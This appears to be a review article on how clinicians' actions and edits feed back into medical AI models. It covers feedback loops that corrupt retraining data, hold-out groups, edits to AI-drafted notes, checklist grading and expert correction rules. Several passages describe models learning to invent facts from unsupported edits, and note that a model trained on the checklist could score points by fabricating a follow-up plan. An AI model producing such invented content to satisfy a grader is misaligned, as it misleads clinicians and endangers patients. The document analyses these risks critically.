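A standard accuracy measure, the area under the curve (AUC), could miss all of this. The AUC is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a random patient who died than to a random survivor, so it depends only on the order of the scores and doesn't change when the cut-off moves. With logistic regression, a common type of model, the AUC stayed stable while false positives multiplied, though it fell with random forests, another common type. A random forest trained on data from 1996 and 1997 and never updated beat one that Adam and colleagues updated every year with the loop running, although yearly updates helped considerably when there was no loop.

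When simulated clinicians followed the model only some of the time, false positives rose more slowly, so overrides can protect the training data as well as the patient. Matching the clinicians' trust to the model's measured error rate was less reliable. It helped with one type of model but failed with random forests, because the rising cut-off made the model look better on the original records, which increased the clinicians' trust.

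Adam and colleagues call their analysis a worst case. It assumes that a patient who would have survived always dies if a clinician trusts the model and gives up on them, and that the model's failure to predict a death does not change the outcome.

### When treatment works

Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022), in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, simulated clinicians acting on a model's correct warnings and saving patients. Even when clinicians prevented only 5% of the deaths the model had correctly predicted, retraining it once cut its specificity (the share of survivors it correctly identified) from 0.44 to 0.27 and its AUC from 0.82 to 0.74.

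The effect is surprisingly large for so few changed outcomes, and another assumption may explain part of it. The researchers also assumed that clinicians neglect some patients with low scores, so they changed the outcome from survival to death for 1% of the patients the model had correctly cleared. In a unit of 1,000 patients with 100 deaths, each assumption would change about four records. Deaths among patients who looked safe are hard to predict, and a model that must still catch 90% of deaths has to flag many more people to include them.

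Acting on one model's advice can also spoil the training data for a later model, even if the hospital never retrains the first. In a second simulation, a hospital used one model to prevent kidney injury and later built another to predict death. Of the 1,074 deaths in the second model's training data, 404 had followed a kidney injury. When clinicians prevented the injury in half of the cases that the first model correctly predicted, 185 of those deaths no longer appeared in the records, and the second model's specificity was 0.54 instead of 0.63.

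### Good accuracy after a harmful change

van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, proved that a model can harm patients while its AUC stays the same or improves. In their example, a hospital has been giving palliative radiotherapy to everyone with a certain advanced cancer. To reduce overtreatment, it starts using a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour grows, and treats only patients with slow-growing tumours, who live longer. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withdraws treatment from the patients it helps most.

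In an invented example, 60 of 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 40 of 100 with fast-growing tumours survive six months with radiotherapy, giving an AUC of 0.60. If the fast-growing group does not receive radiotherapy, only 25 of them survive. The AUC rises to 0.68 even though 15 more people have died, because the two groups' outcomes are now further apart.

By contrast, when an alert brings a helpful treatment to high-risk patients who previously went without it, a falling AUC indicates benefit, because the treatment has moved their outcomes closer to everyone else's. These results assume that the hospital previously treated everybody or nobody and that the model splits patients into two groups, so they are more useful as a warning about accuracy measures than as a test a hospital can apply directly. Balcarcel and colleagues suggest checking how often clinicians followed the advice,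 because if they usually did, a drop in accuracy may be a sign of success. An override log would supply that information.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues also show that if a model's predicted risks are correct both before and after clinicians start using it, its use has changed nobody's outcome. They call such a model useless for decisions. This goes slightly too far, because a model could spare patients a treatment that has unpleasant side effects and no survival benefit, and its survival predictions would stay correct. But they are right about models meant to prevent the outcome they predict.

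*Artificial intelligence in acute and critical care*, a paper from April 2026, recommends judging models by whether acting on their output improves outcomes compared with usual care. Where a randomised trial is impossible, it suggests writing the protocol for the trial one would have run, then following it as closely as existing records allow.

### When the model copies the clinicians' suspicion

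A model can also learn from clinicians' judgement without a feedback loop. A doctor who suspects sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, orders a lactate test or blood cultures. If the model's inputs include whether a test was ordered, it can predict sepsis from the doctor's existing suspicion. Clinicians' judgement can also affect the outcome the model is trained to predict, for instance if developers date the start of an infection from the first antibiotic.

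*When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (Yang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) cites an early version of a sepsis model from Epic, a large supplier of health records software. The model had an AUC of 0.62 on predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis, but only 0.47, slightly worse than chance, after excluding those made after the first sign that staff were planning treatment. In a similar test, an updated version's AUC fell only from 0.82–0.92 to 0.80–0.90, so the weakness is not inevitable.

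A model that nobody sees cannot create a feedback loop, because it cannot change anyone's treatment, but it can still rely on doctors' suspicion. The two problems need different remedies. Withholding the model from some patients gives clean data on untreated risk, but doctors will still order tests for those patients when they are worried. To find out whether a model gives early warning, developers have to test it on the period before anyone ordered the tests. The problems could combine if an alert prompts a lactate test and the next version of the model treats that test as evidence of illness.

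### Remedies and what they cost

Many hospitals avoid the loop by never updating their models. *Implementation and Updating of Clinical Prediction Models* (Saelmans, Seinen and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 56 models in clinical use and found that developers had updated seven (13%). The lack of updating may be one reason the evidence comes mainly from simulations. But an old model becomes less accurate as medicine changes. Even a simple recalibration, which only adjusts predicted risks to match recent outcomes, would lower the estimate in the warning-sign example from 30% to 15%.

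The easiest fix is to discard the affected records. Adam and colleagues found that dropping every new record in which the model had predicted death worked almost as well as removing only the false ones. In Vaid's simulations, however, dropping the patients whose predictions clinicians had acted on did not fully restore specificity. Discarding records also prevents the model from learning about any real change in the patients it considers most at risk.

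The hospital can keep **a group managed without the model** by withholding the model's scores for some patients and retraining only on those patients. In the example, it might withhold the alert for 40 of the 200 patients, chosen at random. If clinicians treat none of them, 12 deteriorate, the estimate stays near 30%, and the model keeps issuing the alert. In practice, clinicians would treat some of these patients on their own judgement, so the group shows the risk under ordinary care without the model, which is usually what the hospital needs to know. The drawbacks are that six more patients deteriorate in the example and that an estimate from 40 patients is imprecise.

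A randomised trial's control group also provides data that the treatment has not changed. Chen, Sjoding and Wiens (2025), in *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention*, show how to use the treated patients too, by reweighting them to resemble patients who would or would not have had the outcome without treatment. Averaging the accuracy in the two groups without this reweighting can select the wrong model, because it favours one that gives high scores to patients who deteriorate even with treatment. Chen and colleagues add that pausing the treatment for everyone would also give clean data, but a hospital with a team dedicated to the treatment would have to send those staff home or find them other work.

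**Modelling the treatment.** Developers can instead estimate each patient's risk under a stated treatment, for example "with no treatment in the next six hours". This doesn't require withholding the alert from anyone, but the hospital must know which treatment each patient received and why. If the reasons are missing from the records, the estimates can be badly wrong, as in the earlier example where clinicians left safer patients untreated. The usual statistical corrections also fail if clinicians treat everyone above the threshold, as they do for hotline calls that every worker screens out.

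A partial solution is to compare patients just above the threshold with patients just below it, who should be nearly alike. *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction* (2025) extends this method to models that change during the study. A patient with a 12% risk might get treatment when the threshold is 10% but not after it rises to 15%, so updates create useful comparisons. The method fails if clinicians can adjust the inputs to get the recommendation they want. It also measures the effect of the recommendation, including cases where someone overrode it.

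After the alert has disappeared, the hospital could restore it for a random tenth of patients with the sign. Of 200 patients, about 3 of the 20 with an alert would deteriorate, against 54 of the 180 without one. The difference between the groups would be too small to rely on, but the 30% rate among patients without an alert would be an obvious warning. This check gives extra care to a few people instead of withholding it, though some may receive treatment they don't need. It could also recover advice that a system stopped giving because it learned clinicians' preferences. Adam and colleagues reject such random variation because clinicians would stop trusting a model that gives different advice for two similar patients. Labelling the alert as part of a safety check might reduce that problem, but nobody appears to have tested this.

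In a staged update, the hospital gives the new version to a randomly chosen half of its wards and compares patients' outcomes before going further. With 100 patients who have the sign in each half, about 15 would deteriorate on the old version and 30 on the new one. The hospital would have a good chance of noticing the difference, and the update would cause 15 avoidable deteriorations rather than the 30 a full release would cause. Balcarcel and colleagues recommend randomising units or hospitals in this way when a model is first introduced, but warn that a full trial can take years, by which time the model may be out of date. A hospital that updates every few months could not run a full trial each time.

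### Is it right to withhold a model from some patients?

Doctors have a duty to use whatever helps their patient, and managing a group without the model breaks that duty to some people to benefit others. Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management*, argue that such groups are nevertheless generally necessary. If every doctor uses the score for every patient, retraining gradually makes the score worse for all patients, and the harm has no upper limit. In the invented example, six people deteriorate so that 30 others in the next group do not.

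But the six did not agree to this. Asking for consent would respect their choice, but volunteers differ from other patients, so the retrained model might be wrong for the people who declined. Withholding the model from randomly chosen hospitals or regions would let each doctor treat all of their patients alike, but care would then depend on where someone lives. Chislett and colleagues favour random selection on statistical grounds, but accept that consent may be ethically necessary and that some risks are too great even for volunteers.

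The dilemma is sharpest for the best models, because an alert that prevents more harm spoils its own training data faster and is more dangerous for a patient to go without. Withholding a ten-year heart disease risk score from a small random group seems defensible, since doctors can still prescribe statins without it and have time to correct a mistake. Withholding an alert about patients who may collapse within hours is much harder to justify. For such alerts, modelling the treatment or staging the updates looks better, even though both give less certain answers.

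### An update that breaks clinicians' habits

Even if the training records are sound, an update can cause errors by making clinicians' knowledge of when the model tends to be wrong out of date. Suppose a model is wrong in 100 of 1,000 cases, and clinicians have learned to catch half of those errors, leaving 50. A new version corrects 70 of the old errors but makes 40 new ones, so it is wrong in 70 cases. Clinicians still catch 15 of the 30 remaining old errors but none of the new ones, so 55 errors reach patients. If clinicians also keep overriding the model in the 35 corrected cases where they used to be right to do so, 90 errors reach patients.

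Overall accuracy cannot reveal this. *Prediction models developed using artificial intelligence* (Yusufujiang, Andaur Navarro and colleagues, 2026) uses deep vein thrombosis to illustrate that models with similar overall performance can give the same person very different predictions.

Ötleş and colleagues proposed a more specific measure in *Updating Clinical Risk Stratification Models Using Rank-Based Compatibility* (2023). It starts with all the pairs of patients, one who had the outcome and one who didn't, that the old model ranked correctly. The measure is the share of those pairs that the new model also ranks correctly. Rewarding this during training made updates more compatible with little loss of accuracy. A perfect score is not the goal, though, because a copy of the old model would get one without correcting anything.

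Siddappa, Raju and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?*, studied 78,475 emergency visits. They added laboratory results to a model that predicts hospital admission three hours after arrival. After the update, the list of the 20% of patients at highest risk included more of those who were admitted. This overall gain hid a loss among admitted patients who had no laboratory results yet. The list included only 4.2% of them, compared with 18.8% after ordinary retraining on the old inputs. At a second hospital, the figures were 4.9% and 22.6%.

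Patients with laboratory results tended to be sicker, so ranking the others lower is partly reasonable. It is also a form of the shortcut that Yang and colleagues describe, because a missing test often means that no doctor was worried enough to order one. A seriously ill patient whom nobody has tested is exactly who a list should bring to a doctor's attention, and clinicians used to the old list would have no reason to think it had stopped doing so. Siddappa and colleagues restored most or all of the lost detections, with almost no downside, simply by setting separate alert thresholds for patients with and without results.

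## Clinicians' edits to AI drafts: training data, checklists and correction rules

Language models now draft many of the notes and summaries that clinicians sign. An ambient scribe, for example, records a consultation and writes a draft note, which the clinician corrects before it enters the patient's record. If the software keeps both versions, every corrected note shows where the clinician disagreed with the model, and nobody has to fill in a form. Since 2023, developers have used clinicians' edits and comments to train models and to write checklists for scoring drafts. They have also begun turning experts' corrections into rules that change a model's output, though so far mostly outside medicine. In the training experiments, models that learned from unsorted edits began to invent more facts.

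### What clinicians change, and why

In *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared drafts with final versions of 200 edited notes by 73 clinicians at the University of California, Irvine. They divided the changes into 713 edits, each covering one or more sentences. Of these, 40% involved tests, procedures and orders, 30% symptoms, 27% medications and 26% diagnoses. Only 4% changed how certain a statement sounded. One clinician changed a dose of an epilepsy drug from "one pump" to 500 mg.

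Many edits correct factual errors, but clinicians also edit to meet billing, legal or evidential requirements. When the Irvine team interviewed 30 clinicians for *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026), 17 mentioned protecting the accuracy of the record and 25 mentioned these requirements. One doctor writes "low suspicion for lupus" instead of ruling the disease out, as legal protection in case the diagnosis changes. Another said that billing for cancer treatment requires far more detail about consent than doctors naturally say to a patient.

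Other edits reflect habit. *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (2026) concludes that clinicians mainly shorten and reorganise drafts, some much more than others. *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026) reports that, in the passages they replaced, clinicians added hedging more often than they removed it, though the pattern differed between vendors and specialties. Training a model on all these edits therefore teaches it billing practice and personal taste as well as medicine.

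### Edits that the model could not have made

The simplest way to train on edits is to give the model the same input, with the clinician's final version as the right answer. Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Feedback*, warn that this can teach a model to make things up. For example, clinicians might add potassium results that were missing from the model's input. After training on hundreds of these edits, the model may learn that a good summary contains a potassium result, and invent a plausible number when the input has none.

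The researchers, from the scribe company Abridge and two universities, examined 30,000 real encounters from 2023 to 2026. They estimate that 45.6% of the edited notes contain at least one addition that the model's input did not support. A language model used as an automatic tagger flagged 57% of the notes, and one researcher checked 20 notes by hand and confirmed 80% of the flags (0.57 × 0.80 = 0.456). Because the researcher checked only 20 notes, the share of correct flags could plausibly be between 58% and 92%, which would put the estimate at 33% to 52%. The estimate would be higher if the tagger missed any notes with unsupported additions.

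An unsupported addition is often true. The clinician may have examined the patient, or spoken to a relative after the recording stopped. Likewise, a doctor who overrides a recommendation may know something that is missing from the chart.

Jeong and colleagues sort each edit by whether it changes clinical content or only format and style, and by whether it reflects what clinicians in general would want or one person's preference. They also sort clinical edits by whether they are grounded, meaning that the model's input supports them. The table applies these distinctions to an invented summary that reads "He received antibiotics and improved."

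| Edit | Clinical? | Grounded? | Personal? | Use for training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change "antibiotics" to "vancomycin", which the nursing notes record | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Add that his daughter will manage his tablets, which she said by phone | Yes | No | No | No |
| Turn the paragraph into bullet points | No | Does not apply | Yes | Only if the developer wants that style |

### Training on raw and filtered edits

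Real edits of this kind are private, so the researchers built a partly artificial set from MIMIC-III, a public collection of hospital records:

1. Three small language models each drafted summaries of hospital stays from the notes written before discharge. The set covers 5,821 admissions, minus those with too many notes for a model to read.
2. GPT-5.5, a much larger model from OpenAI, edited each draft to match the summary that a clinician had actually written, first in its facts and then in its style.
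3. GPT-5.5 also split the changes into single edits and sorted them.
4. The researchers undid the unwanted edits by removing additions, restoring deletions and putting back the original wording.
5. They trained each small model separately on all the edits, on a version without the ungrounded ones, and on a version without the ungrounded or personal ones.

Training on all the edits brought the summaries closer to what clinicians had written, but made them less faithful to the notes. In the table, the first score measures how much the medical terms overlap with those in the clinician's summary, from 0 to 1. The second rates factual accuracy from 1 to 5.

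| Model | Overlap before and after | Accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.229 → 0.359 | 2.32 → 2.14 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.253 → 0.380 | 3.39 → 1.94 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.290 → 0.363 | 2.92 → 1.95 |

All three models would seem improved if judged by overlap alone. But a made-up detail can raise the overlap score if it happens to match the clinician's summary.

Training without the ungrounded edits still brought the summaries closer to the clinicians' versions, with little or no loss of faithfulness. The summaries also became longer, with Qwen's average rising from 109 to 220 words, and longer summaries usually give a model more chances to make errors. Removing the personal edits as well made Qwen and Llama more faithful but reduced the gain in overlap with the clinicians' versions, so some edits the tagger labeled personal were probably useful.

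In a small expert comparison, eight nurse practitioners judged which summaries were more faithful to the notes for 10 admissions, with three rating each comparison. They preferred the untrained model to the one trained on raw edits in eight admissions. The model trained on grounded edits matched or beat the untrained model in nine admissions, and the one trained without personal edits did so in six. With only 10 admissions, the gap between nine and six could easily be due to chance, but the result for raw edits agrees with the larger automatic tests.

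The sorting is least reliable at separating general edits from personal ones. The tagger agreed with the experts' majority view on 13 of 25 edits, about the rate expected by chance, and the experts were unanimous on only 16. Agreement was better on whether an edit was clinical (18 of 24) and whether it was grounded (117 of 150 for Gemma's drafts). A hospital therefore shouldn't discard an edit as one doctor's quirk just because a tagger labels it personal. It could instead check how many clinicians make the same change.

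The artificial edits also differ from real ones. The small models wrote short drafts, so matching them to the clinicians' summaries usually meant adding text, whereas clinicians who use scribes mostly cut text. The public records may lack notes that the original doctors could read, so some edits that look ungrounded may not be. GPT-5.5 both made the edits and sorted them, although the main findings largely held when Claude Opus 4.8 did the sorting.

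Sorting edits by groundedness leaves two other problems. An edit that pads a note for billing can be fully grounded and still be poor training data. Training on final versions also treats every sentence the clinician left unchanged as correct, including errors the clinician missed. Automation bias makes such errors likely, and a hospital would need someone to check a sample of unedited text to find out how common they are.

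The ungrounded edits are still useful, though not for training. If clinicians keep adding the same laboratory result, the software should probably receive it before writing the draft. Developers can also train a model to prefer the edited version over the draft. A 2026 proposal applies this kind of preference learning to treatment decisions.

### From 22,000 comments to 25 questions

Clinicians can also rate a draft and comment on it, for example to say that it omits part of the discussion. In *From Feedback to Checklists*, Zhou, Giorgi and colleagues (2025), most of whom worked at Abridge, turned comments from about 22,000 encounters into a checklist for the assessment and plan section of the note. The checklist consists of yes-or-no questions, and "yes" always means a better note. One early example is whether the note gives follow-up plans and dates for each problem. Another language model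 usually judges the draft, and the score is the share of questions the draft passes.

They built the checklist in five steps:

1. **Generation.** A language model read the comments in batches and proposed questions.
2. **Merging.** Software measured how similar the questions were in meaning, and a language model combined each group of near-duplicates into one.
3. **Applicability.** Another model removed questions that would not apply to every visit or that required other sections of the note.
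4. **Enforceability.** For each question, the researchers took 10 notes that passed and had each rewritten to fail. They dropped the question if the grading model caught fewer than 70% of the failures.
5. **Selection.** A search program chose the final set of questions.

The enforceability test removes advice that sounds sensible but that a grader can't apply reliably. For the selection, the program maximised the score

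α*C* + (1 − α)*D* − λ*k*,

where *C* is the share of comments that the questions address, *D* measures how little the questions overlap and *k* is the number of questions. The weight α balances coverage against overlap, and λ is a penalty for length. If α is 0.5 and λ is 0.01, for instance, a question that raises coverage by 0.04 without affecting overlap adds 0.02 and costs 0.01, so it stays. A question that raises coverage by only 0.01 adds 0.005 and is not worth its place.

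The result was a checklist of 25 questions. Zhou and colleagues compared it with 10 questions that a language model wrote without seeing any comments. Those 10 questions addressed 97.8% of the comments and the new checklist addressed 98.8%, so clinicians' feedback added few new topics. The feedback seems to have helped more with detail. The new checklist predicted clinicians' star ratings with an accuracy of 0.70, compared with 0.62 for the 10 questions.

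That comparison is weaker than it sounds. The researchers predicted each rating from which questions the clinician's written comment touched on, not from how the note scored. A comment about missing information strongly suggests a low rating, whether or not a grader could have found the fault in the note. The longer checklist also gave the prediction program 25 inputs instead of 10.

To test sensitivity, the researchers damaged good notes by deleting sentences or whole sections, shuffling the text, repeating sentences or inserting irrelevant ones. On average, scores fell about two and a half times as far on the new checklist as on the shorter one. Scores on the shorter checklist did not change significantly when the researchers repeated sentences or made the text incoherent. In 109 pairs of notes that experts had compared, the preferred note scored significantly higher on the new checklist,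 but not on the shorter one.

None of these tests measured patient outcomes. They show that the checklist reflects some of what clinicians like in a note, which may or may not help the next doctor who reads it. Training a model to score well is also risky because the checklist has no "not applicable" answer. If nobody discussed follow-up during a visit, the model could gain a point by inventing a plan. Developers would need a separate check that the visit supports what the note says.

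### Standards that change during grading

In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) found that people often don't know what they want before they see the drafts, which is another problem with checklists. They built EvalGen, a program that suggests criteria for judging a language model's output and writes several possible tests for each. The user marks some outputs as good or bad, and EvalGen keeps the tests that best match those marks. A useful test fails the outputs the user dislikes without failing many that the user likes.

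Nine professionals who worked with language models graded outputs from a model. They started with criteria for grading but changed them as they graded, and some went back and altered earlier marks. Some of their criteria depended on faults they had not imagined until they saw them. Shankar and colleagues call this change in criteria "criteria drift".

The study was small and involved no clinicians, but the same thing could easily happen in a hospital. Suppose a doctor grades 50 summaries and decides at the thirtieth that a missing follow-up date is a serious fault. The first 29 grades then follow a different standard from the rest. If developers use all 50 grades to train a model or choose checklist questions, they will treat the doctor's change of mind as inconsistency. The doctor should regrade the first 29, and the record should show which version of the criteria each grade used.

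A new model can also change which criteria matter. Comments on an older scribe describe that scribe's faults, and its replacement may make different mistakes that no question on the checklist covers. The new model might then score high partly because the checklist tests for its predecessor's mistakes. Developers can guard against this by asking clinicians to read some high-scoring drafts from each new model without using the checklist.

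### Agent Gym: from an explanation to a narrow rule

An organisation can also leave the model unchanged and correct its output afterwards. *Agent Gym* (Ghiasnezhad Omran, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google Cloud system that does this for AI agents, which are programs that use language models to carry out multi-step tasks. The working example is invoice processing. The system keeps the agent's original answer on file beside the corrected one.

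In an invented case, the agent rejects a plumber's invoice because it has no work authorisation form. An expert explains in ordinary language that this supplier doesn't need the form for emergency repairs. Agent Gym then works as follows:

1. A language model drafts a rule with exact conditions, for example that the supplier is this plumber and the reason for rejection is the missing form. It also drafts an action, in this case to carry on processing the invoice.
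2. Ordinary code checks that the rule has a valid format and applies to the invoice that prompted it. If it doesn't apply, the language model broadens the conditions.
3. The code runs the conditions on a sample of other cases. Suppose they also match six invoices for planned work. The language model narrows the rule by adding that the job must be an emergency.
4. The system repeats these checks up to three times. If the rule still catches unintended cases, the expert sees a warning.
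5. The expert approves the rule, asks for changes or rejects it. An approved rule goes on file with the approver's name, the date and the cases it was for.

Code controls the checks, so the language model can't skip them. Code also determines whether a rule applies to a new case, and it always gives the same answer for the same case. The correction itself may be less predictable because some rules insert a fixed value, but others use a language model to work out the right value or finish a task that the agent stopped too early.

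Agent Gym resembles ripple-down rules, except that it checks a new rule against only a sample of old cases, so the rule can still change the results for cases outside the sample.

The check also counts the cases a rule would affect but doesn't establish the right answer in them. In the example, the agent may also have been wrong to reject the six invoices for planned work, in which case narrowing the rule would preserve six errors. The checks guarantee only a rule's format and where it applies within the sample. Its correctness still depends on the expert, although Ghiasnezhad Omran and colleagues write that the checks guarantee it.

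The evaluation so far covers only the software. Google Cloud published a working version with tests of the rule conditions, the corrections and the detection of conflicts between rules. The paper does not report how much the rules improved accuracy, how often experts approved bad rules or how long the work took. The paper covers only invoices, so the method's value for clinical notes is unknown.

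### Testing a correction on withheld examples

Two other systems from 2026 test each correction on examples that the language model did not see when writing it. In *RuleChef* (Kovács, Verdha and Recski, 2026), a language model writes text-matching rules that find personal information in court decisions. The program accepts a change only if the rules' overall score on withheld documents does not fall, or if their precision improves.

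For items with a regular format, such as dates and case numbers, the first set of rules scored 74.2 out of 100. Repeated revision without this check lowered the score to 63.2, because the model wrote rules that fitted the particular mistakes it had seen. With the check, the score rose to 83.5.

The researchers then tried human feedback. They wrote one sentence about each of three faulty rules, including an instruction not to mistake case numbers such as 1432/03 for quantities. In 92 seconds, the program raised the score for quantities from 5.7 to 35.6. Scores for the other two types of item rose by 3.4 and 0.6 points. The score for demographic details, whose rules had received no criticism, fell by 2.7 points. Repeated runs varied by about three points, so that fall may be due to chance. Still, a check on the overall score can in principle allow one type of item to get worse while others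 improve.

The second system, described in *Answering clinicians' questions over trial evidence tables with verifiable, feedback-driven language models* (Roy Choudhury, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026), is closer to medicine. It answers questions about a table of 159 records from cancer drug trials. Clinicians may ask about facts the table implies but does not list, such as which platinum drug a treatment included. When someone corrects the answers, a language model writes a short program that reproduces the corrected values.

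If there are at least six different values, the system withholds 30% of them while the model writes the program. It accepts the program only if the program gets at least 90% of the values the model saw and at least 90% of the withheld values right. Some corrections are simple lists, such as brand names for drugs, so no program could work out an entry it has never seen. For these, the system accepts a program that reproduces 95% of all the values.

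The researchers simulated corrections on 299 questions by supplying the reference answers, then tested the system on 1,201 others, where its score rose from 77.9 to 84.9 out of 100. When the corrections covered only half the trials, accuracy on the other half still rose from 84.1% to 90.5%, so the programs had learned something more general than a list of answers. The score rose most on questions about dosing schedules, from 21.0 to 93.1.

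On one set of 17 questions, about drugs that block the growth of blood vessels, the score fell from 100 to 5.9 because the system reused a program it had learned for a related kind of question. The withheld values had tested whether the program answered its original kind of question correctly, but not whether the system would apply it to the right questions. Agent Gym tests where a rule applies but not whether the answer is right, so a hospital would want both tests.

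Roy Choudhury and colleagues conclude that an expert should approve each learned program. No clinician used the system in the study, and real corrections would contain mistakes and disagreements that the reference answers did not.

### Reading, reversing and retiring a change

Training, checklists and correction rules differ in how easily someone can find out what changed and undo it.

| Change | Can people read it? | Can they reverse it? | How can they retire it? |
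|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model | They can read the edits used, but not what the model learned from each | Only as a whole, by restoring the earlier version | Train again without the outdated edits |
| Checklist | Yes, though the grading model's judgement is harder to inspect | Delete the question and score the drafts again | Review the questions when the model or the standard changes |
| Correction rule | Yes, though some rules call on a language model | Switch off one rule | Check whether the original output still needs correcting |

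Jeong and colleagues trained small sets of additional weights and left the original models unchanged. Developers can remove a set of these weights in one step, but they can't remove the effect of a single bad edit. A checklist question is easy to delete, but deleting it does not undo any training already done to make a model satisfy it.

These differences suggest that a rule someone can switch off suits an insurer's billing requirements better than training does, because the insurer may change them next year. Training makes more sense for a common, grounded error that takes many forms, such as leaving out important test results, because no one could write a rule for every version.

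Agent Gym can disable a rule without deleting it and saves a copy of all the rules before each change, but somebody still has to decide when to switch a rule off. Its developers have not yet built regular reviews, records of each rule's performance or automatic expiry. They plan to move frequently used corrections into the agent itself and then retire the rules, which would make those corrections harder to reverse.

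They propose flagging rules that have not applied to any case for some time. Andrikopoulos (2026), in *Tuning the Stochastic Machine*, explains why low use can be a poor reason to delete a correction. When a model follows an instruction not to guess a patient's weight, nothing appears in the log, so the best instructions can look useless. But keeping all of them tends to make models use each one less reliably as the list grows.

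Andrikopoulos, a systems engineer, recommends storing each correction with its date, its reason and the incident behind it, so that reviewers can check how often the risky situation still arises and whether the error has returned. The most direct check is to give the model tasks likely to provoke the old error, with and without the correcting instruction. Retired instructions go into an archive in case the error comes back. The advice comes from one engineer's experience, and the paper reports no measured effects, but the comparison is a sound test that a hospital could run on old cases with identifying details removed.

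RuleChef's results suggest that heavy pruning need not reduce accuracy. With regular reviews to merge or remove redundant rules, a longer run ended with nine rules instead of 36. The smaller set scored slightly lower on items with a regular format (81.7 against 83.5) and higher on names, places and other items that depend on meaning (47.8 against 44.4). But a rule for a rare error will look redundant if the error never occurs in the test documents. In a hospital, a rule about a rare but dangerous drug interaction could be removed this way, so reviewers should test such rules on cases written to trigger them.

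Agent Gym's rules are easier to review than instructions inside a prompt, because they act after the agent has answered and the original answer is kept. If a new version of the agent gets the cases a rule was written for right without it, the rule is no longer needed. A reviewer can check which answer is correct if the rule still changes the agent's answer.

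## A 2026 proposal to weight overrides by clinicians' skill

Agent Gym and RuleChef treat one expert's correction much like another's. Singh and colleagues, at the company Altitude, think this is a mistake in medicine because clinicians differ in skill. In an April 2026 paper, they propose learning from overrides in chronic care roughly as developers train language models on human preferences, with more weight given to clinicians who are good at the treatment in question. The paper contains equations and a software design but no results. Its ideas came from work in a live service, and they write that tests of its predictions are under way. They do not appear to have published results from those tests by early December 2026.

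### Learning from pairs of choices

People find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to write a perfect one, so developers of language models show annotators two answers to the same question and record which one they prefer. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give the example of a person who asked who South Africa's president was. One model answered Jacob Zuma. Another answered Cyril Ramaphosa and warned that this might be out of date, and the person preferred the second answer.

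Developers usually learn from such choices with the 1952 Bradley–Terry model. It gives each answer a hidden score, called its reward, and assumes that the chance of preferring one answer to another depends only on the difference between their scores. The logistic function, σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)), turns that difference into a probability. A difference of 0 gives 50%, 1 gives 73% and 2 gives 88%.

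Developers infer the scores from annotators' choices. If 73 out of 100 annotators prefer answer A to answer B, those choices are most probable when A's score is about 1 higher than B's. With many such comparisons, a model can learn to predict scores for answers that nobody has compared. Developers then train the language model to produce answers that score highly.

Singh and colleagues treat an override as another comparison of this kind, because the clinician saw a recommendation and chose something else. She is also an expert who thought of the alternative herself, and the patient's later health provides a check that ordinary preference data lack.

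Weighting overrides by clinicians' skill makes sense only when an override can be right or wrong. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes an approach that treats annotators' labels as evidence about a fact, which is a reason to choose annotators for their expertise. That reasoning applies to whether a drug keeps patients out of hospital, which is a question of fact. But a clinician may also override a recommendation because the patient would rather take fewer tablets. That choice is the patient's, so the clinician's override shouldn't count for less because she qualified recently.

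### Adding skill to the equation

Singh and colleagues write the probability that a clinician prefers action *a′* to the recommendation *r* as

P(*a′* preferred to *r*) = σ( β(κ) × [*R*(*s*, *a′*, *c*) − *R*(*s*, *r*, *c*)] ), with β(κ) = β₀ + β₁κ.

- *R* is the reward, the value of an action for a patient in state *s* under contract *c*, which describes how the clinic gets paid.
- κ is the clinician's skill, from 0 to 1. Each clinician has a separate κ for each clinical area, such as heart failure drugs, and it can change over time.
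- β(κ) determines how closely the clinician's choices follow the reward.
- β₀ is the part of β that everyone has, and β₁ sets how much skill adds. Both are positive.

Suppose β₀ is 0.5, β₁ is 2 and one action's reward is 1 higher than the other's. A clinician with a skill of 0.9 then picks the better action 91% of the time, and one with a skill of 0.2 picks it 71% of the time. The system therefore treats the more skilled clinician's choice as stronger evidence when it learns the rewards.

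The survey by Liu and colleagues lists several earlier models, from 2020 onwards, with a reliability parameter for each annotator, and a recent one lets reliability vary with the type of question. Singh and colleagues therefore claim too much when they say they believe they are the first to separate annotators' competence from their preferences in this kind of learning. The newer parts of their proposal are the payment contract, the use of patients' outcomes and the application to overrides.

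*Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) applies almost the same equation to online workers, which gives some evidence of how much such weighting helps outside medicine. In one dataset, 4,091 workers judged which of two people looked older. A standard model that ignored workers' reliability ordered 79.0% of pairs correctly, and learning reliability raised this to 79.2%. On a smaller dataset about the difficulty of reading passages, accuracy rose from 68.0% to 69.6%.

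It was hard to show a benefit on the face dataset because its creators had already removed workers who failed easy questions. When Shejole and colleagues added simulated workers who answered at random, always picked the same side or deliberately answered wrongly, the methods that learned reliability performed much better than those that didn't. A clinic's staff are probably more like the screened workers than the simulated ones, though their mistakes may be less random.

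### What each kind of override should change

A reported disagreement is useful only if it changes the right part of the system, so Singh and colleagues assign a different update to each of the five sources of disagreement they identify.

| Source of the override | What the system should update |
|---|---|
| Context: the clinician knows a fact that the system lacks | The description of the patient, so that it includes such facts |
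| Judgement: the clinician disagrees about the same facts | The reward |
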